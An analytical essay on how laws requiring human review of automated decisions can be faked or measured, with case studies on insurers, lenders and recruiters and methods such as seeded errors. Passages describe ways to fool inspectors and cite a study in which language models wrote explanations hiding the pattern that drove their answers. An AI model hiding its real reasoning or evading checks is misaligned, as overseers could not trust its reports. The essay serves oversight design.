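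The ICO describes a clocking-in system that flags an employee as repeatedly late. A human resources manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning, which the ICO accepts as meaningful involvement. That review might catch a miscount, but it won't catch a clock that runs ten minutes fast, because the manager sees the same data as the system. Colorado's "primary evidence" wording seems to require more, and so does California's SB 947 if the reviewer looks beyond the system's data.

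### Cost, paperwork and unhelpful humans

Combined rules are expensive, though how expensive is unclear. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complains on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, that Colorado published no quantitative analysis of compliance costs. He asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the date the duties begin. EPIC, a privacy group, and two other consumer organisations jointly asked for stronger rules.

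The reviewing workload depends on how many people ask for a review. If a lender refuses 1,000 applicants a week, 5% of them object and each review takes an hour including paperwork, the lender needs fewer than two full-time reviewers. Reviewing every refusal would take about 29. Because most people don't ask, a duty to review only on request needs few reviewers but also misses errors.

Organisations can also treat a longer list of duties as a checklist. A company could turn Colorado's record into a form with a box for each item, and a reviewer could tick "considered primary evidence" as quickly as an officer signs under Rule A. Green's written justifications carry the same risk, since a consultant could sell every agency much the same report. Public approval is some protection if the people who approve the report read it and can reject it.

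A rule that always requires a reviewer may also require one where human review doesn't improve decisions. Green accepts that this can happen when the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, since too much human involvement could then make the results worse. Suppose the benefits agency buys the system that makes only 10 wrong recommendations a week. Its officers reject 6 of them, but they also reject 2% of the 990 correct ones, or about 20. The agency then makes about 24 mistakes a week, compared with 10 if it had followed every recommendation.

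However, those mistakes are of different kinds. The officers have cut the number of people who wrongly lose their income from 10 to 4, while about 20 people who aren't entitled keep their payments. The officers do more good than harm if wrongly stopping someone's payments is more than about 3.3 times as bad as wrongly continuing them. Many people would say it is, but a test of accuracy doesn't measure how bad each kind of mistake is.

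### Capping errors instead

A legislator who cares mainly about results could drop the requirement for human control and write a Rule D: "The agency must not wrongly stop more than 10 payments a week." This is a performance rule in Coglianese and Lazer's full sense, because it limits the harm itself. The agency could meet it with better software, more officers or both. The legal scholar Aziz Huq, whom Green cites, comes close to this view. He doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision and proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead.

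Rule D is attractive partly because neither a useless signature nor an officer who makes the results worse would help the agency comply. The inspector could draw a random sample of stopped payments and have experts decide each case again from the original evidence. In a sample of 200, a 5% error rate would produce about 10 mistakes and a 1% rate about 2.

But an average doesn't show who bears the errors. If all 10 wrongly stopped payments belong to part-time workers whose employers pay late, the agency has complied while failing the same group every week. The legislator could set a separate limit for each group, but only for groups that someone has thought of. The 10 claimants also need their money back, so the legislator would still need something like Rule C alongside a cap on errors.

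Rule D also assumes that someone can say what counts as an error. Suppose the agency has overpaid a father who is caring for a sick child, and the law requires it to recover the money unless that would be unreasonable. Two careful officers might disagree, and no record would show which was wrong. Green, citing the philosopher Reuben Binns, argues that individual justice requires human judgement in such decisions, which involve ethics and context.

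Defenders of human control add that accuracy doesn't settle who is entitled to decide. A law student who could predict every ruling of a court would still have no right to sentence anyone. A judge's authority comes from an appointment under law, and the judge has to give reasons and answer for them on appeal. Similarly, a claimant may object to losing her income when no official has taken responsibility for the decision, even if it is correct.

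It follows from this argument that an accountable person must make the choice, but not that an officer must read every file. The ICO gives the example of a business that decides in advance which payment cards to accept and then lets software apply the rule. In the ICO's view, a human made that decision. A system that only compared Marta's wages with the €600 limit would be similar, since lawmakers chose the limit. The comparison doesn't hold when the system has to evaluate something about the person, as it would with the father. For Marta, an automatic decision seems acceptable if the facts are right and an officer has to look at her payslip if she objects.

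## Which requirement is harder to fake

When Marta objects, an officer who reads her payslip can save her from the system's mistake. Producing a record that an officer read it takes much less work, but the record alone doesn't protect her. An organisation fakes compliance when it produces evidence of human control without exercising that control.

An organisation can produce records of human review without meaningful review, even if nobody lies. An officer who approves 250 cases out of automation bias leaves the same log as one whose manager said not to open the files. An article on Mondaq distinguishes three things that organisations call a "control": the promise in a policy, the mechanism that carries it out (a reviewer with training, information, time and protection from pressure), and the record that the mechanism operated. An organisation that fakes compliance has the promise and the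 record but no mechanism.

### The cheapest counterfeit of each rule

The easiest way to fake compliance with Rule A is to sign in batches. A former doctor at the American health insurer Cigna told ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, that it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". At that pace, the benefits agency's 1,000 weekly signatures would take 3 minutes and 20 seconds.

Under Rule B, the agency can have a language model read each file and draft a reason that cites a document in it. An officer can then sign the reasons in batches. If the model costs €0.10 per file, the week's reasons cost €100.

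Under Rule C, the agency can give its officers a working function for restoring payments and then send a standard refusal to everyone who objects. At two minutes per letter, answering 150 objections a week takes five hours.

| Rule | Cheapest counterfeit | Weekly cost | Weekly cost of the real thing | How an inspector could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: signature** | Signatures in batches | Under 4 minutes | 140 hours, at 8.4 minutes per file | Compare the times of opening and signing, or ask the signer about a file |
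| **B: explanation** | Reasons drafted by software, signed in batches | €100 and under 4 minutes | 250 hours, at 15 minutes per file | Cover the decision and the reason, and have the officer decide the file again |
| **C: reversal** | A restore function that officers never use, and standard refusals | 5 hours | 100 hours, at 40 minutes per objection | Lodge a valid objection and see whether and when the money returns |

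The agency can prepare for some of these checks. If the inspector compares opening and signing times, the agency can use a short script to keep each file open for five minutes before the signature. It is much harder to prepare for an inspector who files an objection that looks like any other, because the agency would have to treat every claimant properly in case one of them was the inspector.

### When faking pays

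An organisation that cares only about money will fake compliance when

labour saved > chance of detection × penalty

If an hour of an officer's time costs the agency €40, real review at 140 hours a week costs about €291,000 a year. Batch signatures cost almost nothing, so the agency saves nearly all of that by faking review. If the chance of detection is 5% a year, the penalty must exceed about €5.8 million to outweigh the expected saving. A fine the size of Foodinho's €2.6 million would be enough only if the chance of detection were above about 11% a year.

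Some laws increase the gain from faking human involvement, because they exempt a decision once a human is involved. A human reviewer can remove a decision from the scope of Article 22 of the GDPR and, in California, exempt it from what an article in the National Law Review calls "burdensome compliance activities".

The exemption also makes detection less likely, since people whom nobody told about the system won't complain about it.

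*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) describes the same incentive in a proposed EU directive on liability for AI, which the Commission has since withdrawn. The proposal excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to say that their systems had a "human in the loop" and do no more. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee (transcript on openparliament.ca) described "quasi-automation", in which someone looks at an automated decision for three to five seconds so that the organisation can say a human made it. The witness thought that organisations did this to evade regulation, but the testimony gives no figures.

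Legally, using a token reviewer does not qualify a business for either exemption, but each business judges, at least at first, whether its own reviewers meet the standard. That judgement now matters more in California, where the regulator narrowed its definition of the technology in May 2025 after broad criticism of an earlier draft, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) notes.

How much an organisation gains by faking review also depends on its cheapest honest alternative. Suppose an organisation with the agency's workload could automate openly, with notices, explanations and reviews on request, for €100,000 a year. California and the UK mostly allow this. Faking review would then save at most €100,000, and a €2 million penalty with a 5% chance of detection would cancel that gain. The temptation to fake is greater under Article 22 of the GDPR, which is stricter. It forbids open automation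 outside its exceptions, so for many organisations the honest alternative is real review, and faking it saves the full €291,000.

In Colorado, a company must provide a review on request even if someone signed the original decision, so it gains nothing from a token signature. This seems a better response than permitting more open automation, which would mean fewer people have their case read by anyone before the decision takes effect.

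### Bulk denials at Cigna

ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 on a Cigna system called PXDX, using internal documents and interviews with former staff. The system compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepted for it. It sent mismatches to the company's doctors, who signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months.

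The documents also show why the company wanted the reviews to be so short. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It expected to refuse about 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying without review, and to save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. Former executives said that processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars. On those figures, real review would have cost more than it saved, so the refusals were profitable only with token review. The company also expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

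Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that its doctors did not reject claims without examining them, that it had built the system to pay routine claims faster, and that the reviews took place after treatment and so denied nobody care. A federal judge has allowed part of a proposed class action over PXDX to go ahead, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat*, but the ruling did not decide whether the reports were accurate.

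### Robo-signing and the Uber drivers

In many American states, a lender that wants to repossess a home must go to court, and an employee must swear from personal knowledge that the borrower owes the money. Jeffrey Stephan, who worked for GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month without checking the facts in them, a practice known as "robo-signing". Even if he did nothing else, he had about a minute for each. Several lenders suspended repossessions in 2010 after such testimony became public. In 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states over robo-signing and other misconduct.

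These affidavits resemble Rule B more than Rule A, because the signer claimed to know why the bank was entitled to the house. Courts accepted them in large numbers. Homeowners' lawyers exposed the practice by questioning the signers under oath about what they had done.

Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud, and the drivers argued in court that these were solely automated decisions under Article 22. Uber won at first by convincing a court that the algorithm only helped its staff decide, according to The DPO Centre, a data protection consultancy. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed much of that outcome. It held that Uber had not shown that its employees' part in the deactivations was much more than symbolic.

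It was enough for the judges that Uber could describe a human step but couldn't show what the step contributed. They did not need proof that Uber had set out to deceive anyone. As a court finding, this is firmer evidence than the press reports on Cigna, but it concerns particular drivers, so we can't infer much from it about how often such things happen.

### Low scorers in British recruitment

The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, covers more organisations. The regulator spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 about the software they use to screen job applicants. Most believed the software only supported human decisions, but the ICO concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge (2026) treats this as a key finding.

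The chapter *Meaningful human involvement* explains how this happened. Employers told hiring managers to review every applicant's score and choose who would go on to the next stage. Faced with many applications, managers concentrated on the high scorers. The ICO often saw evidence that they were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of people lower down. In its case study, software marks applicants red, amber or green. The manager reads the green applications but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a manager clicked on each one.

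A manager may really review one applicant and, on the same afternoon, only appear to review another. An inspector who checked only the files of new hires would find careful notes on all of them. To find the token reviews, the inspector would have to sample the files of rejected applicants.

The employers took part voluntarily, and the ICO did not audit them or report how many rejected low scorers in this way. Employers who agree to talk to a regulator are perhaps more careful than the rest, so the problem may be more common elsewhere. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and recruitment staff by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely and so had no human step to fake.

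### Permission requests from coding agents

In the cases so far, careless reviews harmed someone other than the reviewer. Developers who use coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs, are partly protecting themselves when they review an agent's actions. Many of these agents have by default asked the user for permission before running a command that could do damage.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most commands are harmless, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they evidently read them. At some point, 62% of users have switched off the permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about a kind of command.

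Anthropic also ran an experiment to test whether people notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and told them that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command, which the software would not run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands when they appeared early in a session and about 5% when they appeared after 50 or more other requests.

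The company published these figures to promote an automated check that replaces most of the requests, and the testers had none of their own code at risk. A developer with a valuable database might be more careful. But a lack of personal stake doesn't easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because the testers had no more at stake at the start than at the end. A permission log from any of those sessions would record a human decision on every command.

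### Explaining a choice one did not make

People can explain decisions they never made, so an explanation is not necessarily harder to fake than a click. In 2005 the psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall and their colleagues showed 120 people pairs of faces and asked which they found more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at most 26% of the swaps. Otherwise they defended the wrong face, sometimes by pointing to features that the face they had chosen did not have. The researchers called this choice blindness.

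A preference between two strangers' faces matters little, and there may be no real reason behind it to remember. So in 2012 Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tried the trick on moral opinions. They gave 160 people a survey and secretly reversed the wording of two statements each person had already rated. Of the participants, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and many argued for it coherently.

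An officer who signed a decision without reading may still explain it sincerely when an inspector asks. Suppose the inspector hands over Marta's file and asks why the officer stopped the payment. The officer sees a March wage of €1,200 and a limit of €600, and answers within seconds. If the inspector instead covers the decision and asks what should happen to the payment, the officer has no position to defend and is more likely to notice that the payslip covers three months.

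An inspector can check an officer's reason for a benefits decision against the payslip, whereas nobody can check whether a face in the experiments is attractive because of its smile. The inspector will catch a fluent but false reason, but not a sound one that the officer invented after making the decision.

### Reasons at ten cents each

Written reasons used to be a little harder to fake than spoken ones, because somebody had to write them. Writing 1,000 reasons would take the agency's officers 33 hours and cost about €1,300 a week, and an inspector would spot a pasted paragraph at once.

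Language models have removed most of this obstacle. For the €100 assumed above, the agency can generate 1,000 different reasons, each naming the right claimant, month and document. It could also have the model vary the style by officer. The DPO Centre recommends that organisations record a reviewer's reasoning whether the reviewer accepts or rejects a recommendation. That is sensible advice for an honest organisation, but the record alone no longer shows that a reviewer thought about the case.

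The drafts may not even describe how the software reached its result. In a 2023 experiment, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave two language models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% across 13 tasks. Their written explanations made a case for the wrong answer and hardly ever mentioned the pattern. Both models are long out of date, but a newer model that writes more convincing prose doesn't solve the agency's problem, since it can argue well for whichever recommendation the agency asks it to defend.

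### A power that staff are punished for using

Rule C can fail even when the restore function works, because staff may be afraid to use it, as they were at the Polish employment service.

A lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long patients need care after leaving hospital, alleges pressure of this kind. The tool's developer, naviHealth, belongs to the American insurer UnitedHealth. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), brought by the estate of a patient named Gene Lokken and seven other plaintiffs, alleges that managers set a target of keeping stays in nursing facilities within 1% of the length the tool predicted, which is less than five hours for a predicted stay of 20 days. It alleges that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the prediction, whatever the patient needed. It also alleges that when a patient won an appeal, the company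 immediately asked for new medical records so that it could begin the process again. If so, a reversal might not last.

InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* attributes the 1% target to the health news site STAT, which cited internal documents. UnitedHealth calls nH Predict "a guide" and told Healthcare Dive that it does not use the tool to decide coverage.

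No court has decided who is right. The *Order* (2026) of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota requires the company to hand over documents going back to November 2017 on the evaluation, pay and discipline of the staff who recommend how much care to cover. By late September the case was moving towards a decision on whether it could proceed as a class action, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry. The order also matters for inspectors, because evidence of pressure on staff is in personnel records, which an inspector who reads only case files never sees.

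According to the complaint, the tool has a 90% error rate. That figure is the share of appealed denials that were later reversed, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so it can't be the error rate for all patients. The complaint's claim that only about 0.2% of patients appeal is based on 2021 data from a different kind of insurance plan.

*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a 2026 report by the federal watchdog HHS OIG, provides better figures. It covers 19 insurers' decisions in June 2024 on whether to pay for admission to a nursing facility. According to a summary by PALTmed (2026), a professional association, patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of those appealed. For naviHealth's refusals, the reversal rate on appeal was 97%, according to the AHA, which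 represents hospitals. These decisions concern admission, not length of stay, and the figures don't show that nH Predict caused any refusal.

Reversal can work well for patients who appeal and still leave most refusals in place. Here, 18% of refusals were appealed and 95% of those were reversed, so about 17% of all refusals ended in a reversal. Nobody re-examined the 82% that were not appealed. An insurer could still truthfully tell an inspector that it reverses nearly every refusal that patients challenge.

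### Documents and live tests

Inspecting documents catches only careless fakes. Cigna's spreadsheets would have revealed its 1.2-second reviews to any regulator who asked for them, but a company that expects such a request can space out its signatures. Machine-written reasons are the hardest to catch this way because each cites real evidence from the right file.

Both fail a live test in which the officer must decide a file with the recommendation and the reason covered. Seeded errors work similarly, except that the officer doesn't know which case is the test. A weaker test, in which the inspector reveals the decision and asks the officer to defend it, catches officers who have nothing to say but not those who can improvise. Strictly speaking, none of these tests can reveal a violation of Rule A, because an officer who signs without reading still complies with it.

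A live test reveals within a minute whether the function for restoring payments is missing. Of the ways to fake human control, the test is most likely to miss pressure on officers not to use that function, because an officer will readily restore any payment the inspector points to. To detect this pressure, the inspector needs either an objection that the agency can't tell from a real one, or confidential interviews and the kind of records that the Minnesota court ordered UnitedHealth to produce.

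Rule A is therefore the easiest to fake, and Rule B is now almost as easy if the agency can comply on paper. Rule B becomes much harder to fake when officers have to decide files in front of an inspector. Under Rule C, an inspector doesn't need skill to verify a restored payment, because the money arrives in the claimant's bank account and the agency can't forge the bank's records. This check doesn't work for claimants who never object, because they have no restored payment to verify.

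## Which requirement can be measured

Even an agency that fakes nothing may not know whether its officers are in control. The officers may follow every rule in good faith and still miss half of the system's mistakes without anyone noticing.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check compliance. An auditor can use a checklist to check, for example, whether reviewers have been trained and whether the system has a stop button. Alternatively, researchers can run an empirical test, recording which bad outputs reviewers catch over a set period. The checklist takes few resources, but ineffective oversight may pass it. The empirical test needs people who can run experiments, and its results may not hold in another workplace. Someone also has to decide whether to repeat it after every software update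 or change of staff.

According to the law firm DLA Piper, a checklist from the data protection supervisor for EU institutions (EDPS, 2026) includes logs, performance indicators, a way to appeal and an analysis of causes after a failure. EDPS (2025) defined effective oversight as having a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". An organisation could tick every item on the checklist and still not know whether its oversight had that impact, unless its performance indicators measured it.

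*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also judges oversight by how far it reduces harm. It lists three aims in order of difficulty: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and doing better together than either the person or the system would alone. The agency needs only a stopwatch to measure how quickly an officer takes over. To measure error detection, it has to know which recommendations are wrong. To show that officers and the system do better together, it also has to know how well its officers decide unaided.

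### Signatures and minutes

Rule A is the easiest to measure, because the log covers every case and the share of signed stops has no sampling error.

More demanding procedures also produce measurable data. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on AI in software security, suggests indicators of human review that include the median review time compared with the time available, missing fields in the decision records, and the share of decisions in which the reviewer recorded a judgement before seeing the machine's.

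But the median review time can look adequate even when officers barely read almost half the files. If they spend eight minutes on each of 501 files and ten seconds on each of the other 499, the median is eight minutes. An inspector would learn more from the share of files that officers closed in under a minute, and more still from that share for each type of case. The British hiring managers who read the promising applications and glanced at the rest would have had an acceptable median if most of their applicants were promising.

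Even a full list of times shows only how long each file was open.

### Questions about a case

Rule B requires an ability, so the obvious way to measure it is a test. An inspector can ask an officer to explain a case and mark the answer against a list: the decisive fact, the document that proves it and the legal rule that applies. The marking is difficult because inspectors may disagree. Suppose two inspectors each pass 80 of the same 100 explanations and give the same mark on 84 of them. If each had passed 80% at random, they would agree on about 68, so these two reached 16 of the 32 points of agreement possible beyond chance. This proportion, called kappa, is 0.5, which is a weak basis for a fine.

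An officer's predictions are easier to mark. The inspector changes one fact in a file, asks the officer what the system would now recommend, and runs the system on the altered file to check the answer. In Marta's case, the inspector might spread the €1,200 over three months. Since the answer is either "stop" or "continue", an officer who guesses has about a 5% chance of getting at least 8 out of 10 right, but less than a 1% chance of getting at least 16 out of 20. Twenty questions are enough to identify most officers who are guessing.

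However, this test measures knowledge of the system, not of the claimant. Explaining a case back is closer to what Rule B requires, but inspectors are more likely to disagree on that test.

Both tests also take place in an interview, where the officer knows that the answer matters, so they reveal little about ordinary work. Langer, Lazar and Baum count both a reviewer's understanding of a system's limits and automation bias among the psychological requirements that are hard to turn into testable standards. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that expert testimony seems, for now, to be the only viable way to prove that automation bias has occurred. They also point out that people may not agree on what the unbiased result would have been in matters such as fair hiring.

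Rule B is therefore the hardest of the three to measure directly. But the agency wants officers to understand cases partly so that they reject wrong recommendations and accept right ones, and it can measure whether they do.

### Equal override rates, unequal teams

Many organisations know how often their reviewers override the system because they log every override. Suppose three teams review the same 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. The careful team reads the files, the random team overrides 50 recommendations without opening any files, and the suspicious team overrides a recommendation whenever anything looks odd.

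| | Careful team | Random team (on average) | Suspicious team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 40 of 50 | 2.5 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 10 of 950 | 47.5 of 950 | 190 of 950 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% | 23% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 5% | 80% |
| False override rate | 1.1% | 5% | 20% |
| Mistakes after review | 20 | 95 | 200 |

The careful and random teams have the same override rate, but the careful team catches 80% of the system's mistakes and the random team catches 5%. There would be 50 mistakes without any review, and the random team nearly doubles that number.

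Ghanem suggests comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, and argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't reviewing. This comparison exposes officers who approve everything. But the team that overrides at random would look perfect on this measure alone, because it overrides 5% of recommendations and the system is wrong 5% of the time. Ghanem sensibly also measures the share of planted faults that reviewers catch.

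The catch rate isn't enough on its own either. The suspicious team matches the careful team's 80% but also rejects 190 correct recommendations, and an officer who rejected everything would catch 100% of the errors. The catch rate has to be read alongside the false override rate, the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer rejects.

The correct override rate changes with the system, so a regulator can't solve the problem by prescribing one. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models how well people distinguish good AI advice from bad, separately from how ready they are to accept it. When the person and the AI are about equally accurate, people do best if they lean towards neither accepting nor rejecting its advice, but when the AI is more accurate, they do better if they lean towards accepting it. If the agency buys the system that makes only 10 errors a week, the same officers should override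 less often.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise, combines the two rates. Here the signal is a wrong recommendation. Each file leaves the officer with some amount of doubt. Wrong recommendations cause more doubt on average, but the amounts overlap because some correct recommendations look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The officer overrides the recommendation when the doubt passes a threshold.

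An officer who lowers the threshold catches more mistakes and also rejects more correct recommendations. Sensitivity measures how far apart the two groups are in the officer's mind, wherever the threshold lies:

sensitivity = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate)

The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(80%) is 0.842. The careful team's false override rate is 10 out of 950, for which z is −2.307, so the team's sensitivity is 0.842 + 2.307, or about 3.1. The random team overrides right and wrong recommendations at the same rate, so its sensitivity is 0. The suspicious team's sensitivity is about 1.7.

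Suppose the careful team's manager asks it to object more readily. If its sensitivity stays at 3.1 and its catch rate rises to 95%, it will reject about 63 correct recommendations instead of 10. That may be worthwhile if wrongly stopping a payment is much worse than wrongly continuing one, but the officers haven't become any better at reading files.

This distinction helps a manager choose a remedy. Officers with low sensitivity need better evidence, more time or more training. The Polish employment staff who feared punishment for changing the algorithm's result may have recognised its mistakes well but set a very high threshold for correcting them, in which case more training in reading files would not have helped.

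Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied signal detection theory to people who oversee AI. They argue that oversight can reduce risk only if people detect errors reliably, and they count both inaccurate and unfair outputs as errors. Features of the task, the system and the person may affect sensitivity, the threshold or both. The theory applies directly to inaccurate outputs, but someone must choose a standard of fairness before it can be applied to unfair ones, and a reviewer who does well by one standard may do badly by another.

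Their argument is mainly conceptual, but experiments have begun. Jakob (2026), in *Detecting Gender Discrimination*, describes a first step towards measuring people's sensitivity to discrimination rather than speculating about it. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI system had extracted. Their error detection changed with what they were told beforehand and with how the screen presented the information during the task. A team's score therefore depends partly on the screen design, and the agency should test again if it redesigns the screen.

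*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that measures of accuracy and agreement with the AI alone don't show whether a design has changed how much evidence people want before they decide.

The formula also has a weakness, because it assumes that doubt varies equally within the two groups. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019), 31 airport security officers inspected images of bags, once as usual and once with an instruction to report prohibited items more readily. A good measure of ability should have stayed the same, but sensitivity calculated with this formula fell when officers followed the instruction, possibly because prohibited items vary in difficulty and officers' impressions of them therefore vary more than their impressions of harmless bags.

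Wrong benefit recommendations probably vary too, since another person's tax record may be easier to spot than late wages. Sterchi and colleagues recommend also calculating a version that allows for the difference:

adjusted sensitivity = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(catch rate) − s × z(false override rate)]

Here s is the spread of the harmless group divided by the spread of the other, and the suggested value for baggage is 0.5. With that value, the careful team scores 2.5 and the suspicious team 1.6. The careful team is still better, but by less than under the simpler formula. Nobody knows the right value of s for benefit files, so the agency should trust comparisons between teams more when the teams override about equally often.

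### Planting errors

Seeded errors make it possible to calculate these figures, because the right answer to each planted case is already certain. The agency could proceed as follows:

1. Experts pick closed files in which the payment clearly should have continued, and replace the details that identify the claimant.
2. They attach a false recommendation to stop the payment, in the same format as a real one. Some might copy Marta's case, with three months' wages arriving in March.
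3. The software slips these files into the ordinary queue at random times, together with some correct recommendations that the experts have also checked. The checked correct ones supply the false override rate.
4. An officer decides each file as usual. The software records the decision but keeps it from reaching the payment system.
5. The officer then learns that the file was a test, and the agency calculates the rates.

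Airports do this routinely. Real bombs and guns are rare in hand luggage, so many airports use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that the tests also give screeners feedback they would otherwise hardly ever get. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before returning to work. At the airport they studied, screeners caught 88% of the planted items.

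The tests are also meant to reduce misses, which complicates measurement. People miss more targets when targets are rare, and the planted images make them less rare. If the benefits agency adds 40 planted errors to a week's recommendations, the share that are wrong rises from 5% to 8.7%. The officers may become more alert, which is good for claimants. But the agency then knows only the catch rate of officers who expect tests, and that rate may fall if the tests stop.

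Forty planted errors are also too few to measure the catch rate precisely. If the officers catch 32 of them, the rate is 80%, but the 95% Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty that chance adds to a percentage, runs from about 65% to 90%. An inspector who required a catch rate of 70% couldn't be sure whether the agency had passed. With 320 caught out of 400, the interval narrows to about 76% to 84%, but at ten a week the agency would need 40 weeks to plant 400 errors, and the system might change in the meantime.

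Estimates for a single officer are less precise. If an officer catches eight out of ten planted errors, the interval for their detection rate is about 49% to 94%, so a manager's ranking of four officers tested on ten errors each would mostly reflect chance.

### Tests that look like tests

Officers who recognise test cases can pass the test even if they review real cases poorly. Suppose they catch 60% of wrong recommendations in real cases, but recognise 12 of the 40 planted ones and reject all 12. If they catch 60% of the other 28, the measured rate is 72%.

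Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images. By these ratings, 24% contained visible flaws, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and 26% showed something no attacker would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. About a third had at least one of these problems, which were more common when the software placed the weapon among loose items in a tray (65%) than in a bag (8%). The researchers still think the method serves its purpose, since screeners found two-thirds of the images realistic.

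Planted benefit files could have similar flaws. A payslip might use an employer's old logo, or the claimant might never phone. Testers can avoid some of these flaws by copying mistakes that the system really made, but this limits the test to mistakes that somebody has already found.

Seeding also involves deceiving staff, which seems ethically acceptable if they know that the agency plants errors but not where. Because the results for individuals are so uncertain, a missed test should lead to training before discipline. At 8.4 minutes each, 40 planted files take 5.6 hours that the officers could have spent on real ones. The barrier in step 4 has to work every time. In a hospital, where a planted scan could delay a real patient, or in policing, where someone may act on a false match within minutes, it would be safer to run the tests in a simulator.

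### Mistakes that officers share with the system

Officers may catch most planted errors and still miss the ones that the system actually makes. Ghanem proposes a measure of this, the coincident-failure ratio. He developed it for AI models that check the work of other models, but he applies the same reasoning to human reviewers:

coincident-failure ratio = share of all recommendations that are wrong and get through ÷ (system's error rate × reviewers' miss rate on independently planted errors)

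A ratio of 1 means that the officers miss the system's errors as often as other errors. A ratio above 1 means that they miss the system's errors more often than others, and a ratio below 1 means that they miss them less often.

Suppose 100 of the agency's 1,000 files involve late wages. The system makes 30 mistakes in those files and 20 in the other 900. Late wages can mislead the officers too, so they miss 56% of the errors in those files and 16% of the errors elsewhere. If the agency spreads planted errors evenly across the 1,000 files, the officers miss 20% of them, for a measured catch rate of 80%. But they miss about 17 of the system's own mistakes in the late-wage files and about three in the others, so they catch only 30 of the 50, or 60%.

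In this example, 2% of all recommendations are wrong and get through. If the officers' mistakes were independent of the system's, the share would be 5% × 20%, or 1%. The ratio is therefore 2. The extra percentage point is the covariance. It arises because the files that are hard for the system are also hard for the officers.

Ghanem expects the ratio to be higher when reviewers see the machine's verdict before forming their own. The paper reports no new experiment, but it proposes testing this hypothesis by measuring the ratio with each order and comparing the results. Ghanem also advises organisations to measure the ratio again after every model change and to replace the planted cases regularly, because the result is only as good as the set of cases.

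Estimating the ratio takes a lot of expert time. To find out how many wrong stops its officers approved, the agency needs experts to decide a random sample of approved cases again from the original evidence. At 40 minutes per case, a sample of 200 would take about 133 hours and contain only about four of the 20 mistakes. The agency could pool several months of samples, or use the ratio only for kinds of case where it already suspects mistakes.

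### Timing a reversal

Rule C is easier to measure than Rule B because it has a deadline. In a drill, an inspector arranges for the agency to wrongly stop a test claimant's payment, submits a valid objection and checks whether the agency restores the payment by the deadline.

The average time can mislead. Suppose harm becomes permanent after 30 days, and the inspector runs 20 drills. In 17 of them the money arrives after 12 days, and in the other three after 52. The average is 18 days, well under the limit, but 15% of the reversals came too late. Even if all 20 were on time, that wouldn't prove late reversals are rare. If 14% of all reversals were late, a set of 20 drills would still include no late ones about 5% of the time.

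A drill tests only part of the timing condition, because the test claimant knows about the mistake from the start. The agency has to use the dates of real objections to estimate how long people take to notice a mistake, and it has those dates only for people who noticed. A single objection at a quiet time also shows little about how long claimants would wait if a faulty update led to 300 valid objections at once.

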